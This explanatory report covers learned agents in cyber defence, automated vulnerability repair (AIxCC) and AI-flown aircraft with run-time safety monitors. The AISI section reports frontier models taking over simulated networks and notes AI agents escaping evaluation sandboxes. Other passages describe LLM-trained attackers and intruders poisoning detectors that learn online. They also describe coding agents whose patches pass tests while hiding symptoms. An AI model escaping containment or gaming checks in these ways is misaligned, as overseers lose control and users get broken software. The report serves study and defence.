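Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert and obtained scores close to the published ones. They also found that small differences between scores mean little. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65 points between first and second place in the contest. The scores of fixed-rule agents may vary less than KEEP's, but the order of close entries is still doubtful.

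Retraining matters more. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program, then retrained it from scratch three times, and the results ranged from −317 to −190. A customer who trained KEEP the same way could therefore get a much worse defender than the released version.

The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the published tables. This penalty accounts for 41 per cent of the points KEEP loses. If an agent is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the new order without an error message. It still deducts the point if the discarded order was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL Expert check whether they are busy, but an outside supervisor giving them orders may not.

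To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues added a supervising program that knew where the intruder was and ordered restorations. Only 61 per cent of its orders to KEEP took effect, and 36 per cent of those to H-MARL Expert. When the program waited until an agent was free before giving an order, the teams saved a further 173 and 316 points per episode respectively against a damaging attacker. The first results had suggested that H-MARL Expert was much harder to supervise than KEEP, but most of that difference disappeared once the orders took effect. Anyone who uses CAGE 4 to study human supervision could likewise mistake failed orders for evidence that a team is hard to supervise.

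### Attackers trained against the defenders

In *Trident*, which is unrelated to the malware detector of that name, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against frozen CAGE 4 defenders. One language model reads a summary of past attacks and proposes a strategy, a second turns the strategy into code, and the simulator runs the code against the defender. The first model learns from how far each attack gets. For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train attackers that choose one action at a time. The table gives the defenders' average scores.

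| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary trained attacker | Trident's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, directed by expert rules | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, directed by a learned policy | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Five independently trained agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

Trident's attackers increased the losses by 628 per cent on average, compared with 36 per cent for attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Against the third defender, the ordinary attacker did less harm than the scripted one. A tester who had used only the ordinary attackers might well have judged these defenders fairly robust.

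It is less clear that Trident found mistakes specific to each defender, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did. Those adversaries lose to amateurs, whereas Trident's may simply be better attackers than the scripted one, which is inefficient. Even when the scripted attacker fully controls a computer, it spends half its turns looking for other computers if it has not yet scanned that part of the network. In the example Masukawa and colleagues print, their attacker prioritises computers it already controls, where it can do damage.

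Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker with similar priorities by hand, without training it. H-MARL Expert scored −843 against it, almost the same as against Trident's attacker. KEEP scored −1,116, about half the loss that Trident's attacker caused. The comparison is rough because the two teams ran their tests differently, but it suggests that a sensible attack strategy caused most of the extra damage to H-MARL Expert, and that training the attacker added further damage against KEEP.

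Much of this damage was avoidable in principle. By Rice and colleagues' figures, a rule-based defender that could see which computers the intruder held would have lost about 275 points to their attacker. No real defender has that knowledge, but the attacker's strength alone doesn't explain the gap between 275 and 1,116 points.

Masukawa and colleagues also attacked a defender in CyberWheel, another simulator, and its reward fell from 4,575 to 36. Here the ordinary trained attacker did slightly better, reducing it to −66. CyberWheel rewards a defender for luring the attacker to decoys, so an attacker that learns to avoid decoys takes away most of the reward. A buyer would also need to know how many real servers the attacker damaged.

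### Training the two sides together

The natural response is to train the defender against attackers that learn. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, added a trainable defender to a Microsoft simulator that had previously trained only attackers. Training the defender jointly with an attacker made it better at stopping sophisticated attackers. *Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) trained defenders against ransomware, a stealthier long-term intruder, or both. Defenders trained against more than one type of attacker earned better rewards on average, and what they learned carried over to types they had not been trained against.

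In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the British researchers Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024) also report that most of their projects had used five or fewer networks or attackers, and that their defenders overfitted to those few cases. One project therefore trained populations of attackers and defenders against each other. A language model generated 80 networks, which security specialists checked for realism, and the researchers held back 20 for the final test. Defenders trained on more networks did better on the unseen ones.

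These results show that joint training is better than practice against a scripted attacker, but not how much a determined attacker could still achieve. The Go experiments give reason for caution, since KataGo remained beatable after nine rounds of training against successive adversaries. A stricter test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. Masukawa and colleagues have built the tools to do this for CAGE 4, and they propose next using their attackers to train stronger defenders.

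### CASTLE and its British counterpart

DARPA started its own programme in this field, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), in October 2022. It is meant to produce a toolkit that sets up realistic networks and trains agents in them to resist advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay hidden for long periods. DARPA (2022) presented it as a way to make security assessments automatic, repeatable and measurable, whereas existing ones are expensive and often give defenders little they can act on.

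According to MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments*, the work has three parts: building the networks automatically, learning to keep operations going under attack, and listing the paths an attacker might take. The list of attack paths makes CASTLE a testing programme as well as a training one, because human defenders can use it even if nobody trusts the trained agent. DARPA planned for the programme to last four years. Vanderbilt University leads one project, with a $6.89 million grant and partners in Britain and Canada, according to *DARPA CASTLE*, a page by one of its researchers.

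Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme began in 2021, funded by the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Its planners had in mind vehicles and ships that carry no cyber specialists. Miles and colleagues summarise six of its projects, which had mixed results. In a simple test, a learned defender did better than rules written with an experienced specialist in only about half the cases. But unlike the rules, it coped with an accidentally misconfigured network. It also adapted quickly when the researchers gave it new actions.

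Results were stronger in a simulation of a ship's control system. Teams of agents learned to win more than 95 per cent of the time even when they saw only three quarters of the alerts. They could still find successful strategies when each defensive action had only a 50 per cent chance of working. Single agents rarely won. But the attackers followed two fixed strategies, so the figures have the same weakness as the early CAGE scores.

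By February 2025, Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) described several of the programme's ideas as ready to support human defenders. The consultancy leads this part of the work, so it has an interest in reporting progress, but supporting defenders is a more modest aim than replacing them.

### From the simulator to a live network

Rice and colleagues know of no network defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies do automate responses, but with fixed instructions that isolate or reinstall a computer when a known warning sign appears.

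Developers train agents in simulators because training on real networks is slow. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) reports that training an attacker on an emulated network, where real tools run on virtual computers, took days to weeks. Most of the delay came from carrying out real actions and resetting the network after each episode. A simulator avoids this delay by using rules to determine the result of each action instead of carrying it out. However, according to *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), agents trained in simulators generally cannot operate real tools or handle changes in the network's layout.

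On a small scale, researchers on one ARCD project did move an agent from an abstract simulation to a physical test network, where they put it in charge of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. They attacked the network with real techniques, and the agent responded at machine speed. At each of the three stages that Miles and colleagues describe, it chose a narrow block on the offending connection, which they judged suitable. This proves that the move is possible, but three decisions in one demonstration are too few to estimate a failure rate.

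Network size is another obstacle. The largest network that ARCD's trained agents had successfully defended had about 20 computers, whereas real networks have hundreds or thousands. Early results with a different method were more promising. Agents trained on a network of nine computers won 88.4 per cent of the time on a network of 50, but Miles and colleagues called these results indicative and wanted to confirm them.

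A harder problem is that the reward cannot be calculated accurately on a live network. CybORG calculates penalties from a complete, current record of which computers the intruder holds and which users cannot work. On a live network nobody has a complete list of compromised computers, so a successful intruder who stays hidden does not lower the only score the defender can calculate. An agent that continued to learn from such a score would learn to prevent the attacks that people notice.

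### Teaching a defender the wrong lesson

Networks change all the time, so there is pressure to let defenders learn from live traffic. According to DARPA's public page for its *CASTLE* programme, detectors get worse as a network goes through legitimate changes. But, as with attack detectors in industrial plants, an intruder can supply some of the data from which the defender learns, and the damage builds up.

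Suppose a detector raises an alarm when traffic is more than 20 per cent above its baseline, and each day moves that baseline a tenth of the way towards the current traffic level. If an intruder keeps traffic just below the alarm level, the baseline rises by about 2 per cent a day (0.1 × 20 per cent) and doubles in 35 days without triggering an alarm. A second check, comparing the baseline with a fixed record from a trusted period, would raise an alarm after about three weeks if its limit were 50 per cent above the original level. It would also raise an alarm if the organisation's legitimate traffic had grown by half, so someone would have to investigate the cause.

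Experts who label new files are a safeguard for malware detectors, but they see only some of the files. Developers often select these with a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike those in the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone does not cover both models. If the drift detector classes an altered file as similar to the training data, experts may never see it, and the next version of the classifier will not be trained on it.

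An agent that acts on the network gives an intruder another way to attack it, because the intruder can influence the consequences of the agent's actions. Suppose the intruder makes users' work fail whenever the agent restores a certain server. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would learn to avoid restoring that server, and its data would contain no false records, because the work really did fail.

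It is safer to collect live data but retrain offline, test each new version against old and new attacks, and keep earlier versions in case a later one is corrupted. But going back to an earlier version requires knowing when the intruder arrived. Incident response can take months, according to DARPA's page on CASTLE, so the last trustworthy version may be many updates old.

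## Finding and repairing software flaws automatically: the AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA began the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that remove the software flaws intruders use to get into networks. Until the contest ended in August 2025, competing systems had to find flaws in open-source software, prove that they were real and repair them without human help. Learned models did the testing, and they tested ordinary source code rather than the weights of another model.

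The contest revived an idea from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which autonomous systems attacked and patched small compiled programs on a purpose-built operating system. AIxCC used real projects that critical infrastructure depends on, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final.

### The task and the scoring

The organisers copied real projects written in C and Java and planted flaws in them. According to *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), the organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training. (This is not the Zhang of RAND's drone study.) Several of the *SoK* researchers also built the winning system, so their explanation of why it won is not independent.

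Some tasks covered a whole project and had a 12-hour deadline. Others covered only a recent code change, much like a developer's check before accepting new work, and had a six-hour deadline. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
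|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A grouping of submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Teams earned full points for an immediate submission and half for one at the deadline. The organisers then reduced each task's total if many of the team's submissions were wrong. A team lost 6 per cent of its points if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 per cent if 60 per cent were wrong. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. The penalty is lenient, because a volunteer maintainer would probably soon stop reading reports if half of them were wrong.

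### From fuzzing to a patch

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which Team Atlanta built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. The system first compiles several versions of the software project it is testing. Some record which parts of the code have run, and others stop the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. The system also locates the project's harnesses, which are small programs that feed an input to one part of the software.

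The next step is **fuzzing**, in which a program called a fuzzer runs a harness with huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further, much as adaptive stress testing builds on manoeuvres that bring two aircraft closer. ATLANTIS runs several fuzzers in parallel and shares useful inputs among them, because different fuzzers work well on different programs.

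Fuzzers get stuck when an almost correct input produces the same result as any other wrong one. If a program continues only when four bytes of the input match a particular value, and it checks all four at once, a random guess has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of matching. A fuzzer that tries 10,000 inputs a second would need about five days on average. Compressed files are even harder to fuzz, because changing almost any byte makes the file unreadable.

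ATLANTIS uses symbolic execution and language models to get past such obstacles. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions it must meet for the program to reach a given line, and solves them like equations. Language models instead read the code. One group of agents traces which functions call which, marks suspicious places and writes short programs that generate inputs to reach them. A language model is bad at producing a valid compressed file byte by byte, but it can easily write a script that calls a compression library. The fuzzers can use even failed attempts as starting points.

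ATLANTIS verifies each crashing input by rerunning it in a copy of the organisers' environment. When the task is to check a recent change, it also confirms that the input does not crash the old version. It then compares the records of where each crash happened, to avoid writing a separate patch for every input that exposes the same flaw.

ATLANTIS uses several patching agents, each organised differently, to work on the flaw. They look up the relevant code, identify a likely cause and propose a change. The system then compiles the patched program, replays the crashing input and runs the project's own tests. If any of these checks fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Before submitting a patch, the system tests it against further crashing inputs.

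Kim and colleagues, working from incomplete logs, counted 1,003 proofs that ATLANTIS produced in the final, of which 118 passed the organisers' automatic check. A module that handles both C and Java and combines fuzzing with language models supplied 71 per cent of the 118. The C-only and Java-only modules supplied 15 and 13 per cent respectively. These shares do not separate the contribution of language models from that of fuzzing.

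A laboratory experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They ran fuzzers alone, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have a stricter structure. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, 15 of them in tasks about a recent change. Two finalists used fuzzers that steer towards the changed code, but they found none of these 15 that the other finalists missed, so the advantage in these tasks came mainly from language models reading the change. The models failed where they had to do several exact calculations in a row, as when a program encrypts its input before using it.

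### The final of August 2025

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43, which is 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total, so older accounts give lower percentages. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws (22) and patched 25 per cent (15), according to DARPA (2024).

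The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later used the competition's records to count 25 flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched. Finding these flaws is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted ones, which the organisers designed for the test.

A patch took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA gives a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that each successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle counts as a task. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired, though this includes the cost of seven teams duplicating one another's work. Neither the per-task nor the per-flaw figure includes the cost of two years of development or of the experts who checked the patches.

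The table uses results that Kim and colleagues published.

| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Planted flaws found | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 43 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 28 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 34 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 28 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 28 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 41 | $39,800 |
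| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The scores reflect skill at finding flaws less than one might expect. The sixth-placed team found almost as many flaws as the winner, but lost most of its points for patches because of a fault in its submission software. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early and never recovered. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori also lost second place because of its wrong submissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounted for most of the difference in scores, and that a system which dependably applied standard methods would have finished in the top three.

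### Patches that pass every test

A patch can stop a crash and pass a project's tests and still be wrong. For example, if a program crashes on messages too long for the memory set aside for them, a patch might cut every message to 50 characters. This stops the crash and passes the tests if they use only shorter messages, but users lose the ends of their longer messages. Another patch might add a correct length check in one place but leave the same mistake in another.

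Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each planted flaw, they gave a crashing input and the crash report to two coding agents, one from ATLANTIS and the other Anthropic's Claude Code. The ATLANTIS agent produced 57 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the tests, and Claude Code produced 53. Experts read these patches and rejected 26 of the 57 (46 per cent) and 20 of the 53 (38 per cent). The experiment used language models available at the time of the contest, and newer ones may do better.

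Some of the rejected patches suppressed a symptom without fixing its cause. When a program looped endlessly, for example, the agent capped the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Others changed what the software did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another altered the links inside an archive when it only needed to check them. A few added new flaws, such as memory that the program never released.

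Some of the finalists' full systems did better than the single agents, and others did much worse. About 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits' were wrong. All of Shellphish's patches were right, probably in part because it rejected many candidates. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. Only 32 per cent of Theori's patches and 23 per cent of those from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain were right, largely because both systems submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two tasks.

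Replaying the original input against a patched program shows only that one attack no longer works, as with KataGo's ring attacks. The final therefore tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, which makes a partial repair much easier to catch. A patch that wrongly changes what the program does is harder to detect, because someone has to know what it was supposed to do. In a weapon or an aircraft, an undetected change could do more harm than the original flaw.

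### After the contest

All seven finalists released their systems as open source, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used them on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of that money.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some told the team that their own security staff were enough, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Their equipment is also harder to analyse. AIxCC supplied source code and mostly ready-made harnesses, whereas much industrial equipment runs compiled software. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine medical devices.

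For open-source software, repair has become the bottleneck. Trail of Bits and OpenAI run a project called Patch the Planet, in which experts check AI models' findings before passing them to maintainers. By 25 October 2026, the project had publicly reported 1,995 findings, 679 patches written and 466 accepted, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026). About a third of the findings had a patch, and fewer than a quarter had one accepted by maintainers. Not every finding is a serious flaw, but people have to spend time on each one.

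Accepted patches can also introduce faults. Exame also reports that Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 regressions, or things that had worked before but no longer did. Sixteen affected what the software does. The company, which was reviewing its own work, said none broke a security protection. Engineers had been involved throughout, so the errors did not come just from letting a model work alone.

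### Simulated network attacks in 2026

Finding one flaw is only part of an attack on an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models can carry out the rest, using simulated networks called cyber ranges that are built for attack exercises. Its range "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

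Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. The model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could be chance.

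AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, published in December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

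Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports success in 11 out of 11 runs and 12 out of 12 runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate on this network above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.78¹² is about 0.05). The rate may be much lower on other networks. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' misuse safeguards and one of Windows's own protections.

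The absence of defenders may matter more than the other differences. In September 2026 the security company Irregular independently tested GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a success rate of 100 per cent on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score rose only from 51 to 52 per cent, and the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A model that attacks well but is hardly better at evasion than its predecessor could do much worse against an alert security team than it did in Zero Energy. No published range has tested this yet.

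*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer of sandbox-escaping hacks. After that summer, it was clear in 2026 that AI agents under cyber evaluation could reach real outside systems, so test ranges need containment. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits argues that automation helps defenders most. They have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and cheap automation now lets them search all their software. They can also search first, before they release the code, and one good patch protects everyone who installs it. AISI reports that its own staff used AI models this way for two weeks and found a fault in its cloud systems that would have let an attacker impersonate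 other users.

Attackers can use the same tools, though. Running the tools first protects a defender less if the attacker has different ones, because different tools find different flaws. Team Atlanta's winning system found 43 of the 54 planted flaws that the finalists discovered between them, so a defender who ran only that system would have missed 11 that an attacker could find with the others. Running several systems costs more but catches some of the flaws that a single system misses.

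The stronger objection is that defence takes longer than attack. An attacker has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did both in one of OpenAI's own tests, finding two unknown flaws and using them in an attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check it, persuade the maintainer to accept it and install it on every affected machine. AI has greatly sped up the early steps but has helped much less with the later ones. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) quotes security leaders who say that AI already finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Publishing a patch can even increase the risk for those who are slow to install it, because attackers can use the change to find the flaw.

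In Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026), an investor describes a company that finished a six-month engineering project in two weeks, then spent a year getting the certifications it needed before a government customer could use the result. The engineering went 13 times faster, but the whole process shrank only from about 18 months to a little over 12. Investors in this field have an incentive to complain about certification, and one case proves little, but the same arithmetic applies wherever approval takes up most of the time.

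Old military systems are likely to be among the slowest to update. Many run on unusual hardware, sometimes with software whose source code or original supplier is no longer available. Engineers may have to test a patch on the real equipment, and a ship or aircraft may receive it only during planned maintenance. Rules on approving updated software add to the delay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A navy can't take a ship's control system offline during an operation.

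Over time, more attackers can also get tools as capable as today's best. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's estimate that models anyone can download lag the most capable ones by four to six months. If a leading model can find a flaw today, and the estimate holds for that kind of flaw, an attacker could find it in four to six months with a free model that nobody monitors. If an armed force needs a year from today to install the patch, its system will stay exposed for another six to eight months after that.

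Automated repair therefore favours defenders of actively maintained software that users update within days. For equipment that takes months to update, it currently favours the attacker, so the owner must rely on other protection, such as cutting unnecessary connections, watching for intruders and preparing to work without the system. Isolating equipment from the internet helps less than it seems to, because both of AISI's ranges tested what a model can do once it is inside.

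## Changing a learned pilot between flights: the X-62A aircraft

Most military aircraft get software updates slowly, but test crews changed the software of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, between flights and sometimes in the air. They did this during a campaign in which learned agents flew the aircraft. These changes were acceptable because a much older safety system, which the crews did not change, would take control from the agent near any of its limits.

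### Simulated dogfights in 2020

The agents came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019 and aimed to develop automated air combat that pilots would trust. It started with a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams built agents for dogfights (close-range fights) between two simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied. The simplest flew straight and level, while the best learned by self-play against a pool of frozen earlier agents, facing the stronger ones more often. Once a new agent won often enough, it joined the pool and its successor trained against it too.

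The winner, Falco, came from a small company called Heron Systems. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained it for about five weeks, in billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Tseng and colleagues later suggested this kind of variety as a remedy for the blind spots that self-play left in KataGo. On 20 August 2020, Falco beat an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none.

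Falco won all five fights, which puts its true win rate against this pilot above about 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). The contest also favoured Falco. It knew the exact position and motion of both aircraft, and it did damage by holding its opponent inside a narrow cone instead of firing a gun. The simulation left out the training rule that pilots must not pass within 500 feet of each other, and both aircraft routinely broke it. Banger said that years of obeying such rules had made him reluctant to fly as Falco did.

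The fifth and last fight was also an informal adversarial test. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had gone below the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and Heron had tried to correct this before the final. The organisers did not let the agents learn during the event, but Banger could change his tactics, and in this fight he took the combat down to the minimum altitude. Falco stayed above it. One attempt by one pilot is weak evidence that the correction worked in general. The published accounts do not mention anyone training an opponent against the finished Falco, as was done in the attack that beat KataGo.

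### From the simulator to the aircraft

The Air Force Test Pilot School had used its two-seat F-16 for more than twenty years to imitate the handling of other aircraft. It added a system that let software fly the jet, and the aircraft became the X-62A in 2021. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports that learned agents first flew it in December 2022, making 12 flights in 16 days. The flights served both ACE and an Air Force research programme. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager says that agents from four developers fought simulated opponents without major problems, though there were some differences from the simulator. DARPA had planned to fly small drones first, but skipped that step and saved a year or more.

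Some of those differences led to retraining. Pilots told Shield AI, one of the four developers, that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, engineers then built into the training a pilots' rule of thumb that links closing speed to distance. The company, assessing its own product, reports immediate improvements in precision and safety at the next tests.

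*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the campaign, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights took place from December 2022 to September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing a line of code.

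The campaign ended with the first dogfights in which a learned agent flew an aircraft against a crewed F-16. The agent flew defensive manoeuvres first, then nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent, but never had to during the dogfights. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the agent won.

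The safety pilots also had an automatic system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The system was first proven in the late 1990s, and the Test Pilot School left it unchanged for the AI flights. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was therefore no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

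The flights are good evidence that this protection works, but much weaker evidence that the agents are safe. Kohler reports that the pilots did not use their own switch in the dogfights, but does not say how often the automatic trips worked during the campaign. Even if a single unchanged agent had made all 21 flights without an accident, its accident rate could still have been as high as 13 per cent per flight at 95 per cent confidence. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, also cautioned in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that a learned agent may behave differently when testers ask it to do the same thing twice.

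Later work has moved faster and used real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team took a new type of network from training to live flight within six months, whereas training for ACE could take years. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026 agents used an infrared sensor to find a T-38 jet and made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that put an outside developer's agent aboard and tested stricter safety rules. Neither article gives the number of attempted intercepts, so the success rate is unknown. A radar is the next planned addition. Using a real sensor makes the test more realistic than giving the agent perfect information, as Falco had, but an enemy could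 try to deceive the sensor.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16, one of a group that will be used to test several agents at once. A pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. DARPA did not say in the announcement whether the converted jets have anything like the X-62A's safety trips.

### How run-time assurance works

The safety trips are a form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic design, the Simplex architecture, which places verified parts between an unverified controller and the machine. The system repeats four steps many times during a flight:

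1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict where the command would lead.
3. If the aircraft could still recover from there without breaking a limit, the command goes through unaltered.
4. Otherwise, a switch sends the command of a simple backup controller instead. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, for example, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

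*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the choice as a formula:

u = u_learned if the predicted next state lies in S, and u = u_backup otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, and S is the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. S has to be smaller than the set of states within the limits. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and the backup pulls up at 4 g. In a simple model that ignores any delay, the jet loses this much height before it levels out:

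(V² / g) × ln[ (4 − cos 30°) / (4 − 1) ] ≈ 278 metres

At 200 metres above the minimum altitude, the jet is still within its limits but can no longer avoid dropping below that minimum. The monitor must therefore intervene at least 278 metres above the minimum, and a half-second delay in responding would raise that threshold by 62 metres.

Designers usually prove in advance that the backup works, which is hard if the backup is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before accepting a command, the software checks a complete escape path from where the command would lead. If the check fails, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. In the paper's simulated groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers sometimes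 gave unsafe commands.

### Pilots against the monitor

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a gentler kind of run-time assurance on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it now began the backup manoeuvre, which in this case is a level turn through 180 degrees. The constant β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the limit, λ is 1. When λ is 0.75, a pilot command of 0.2 g and a backup command of 1 g to stay level combine into a command of 0.8 g.

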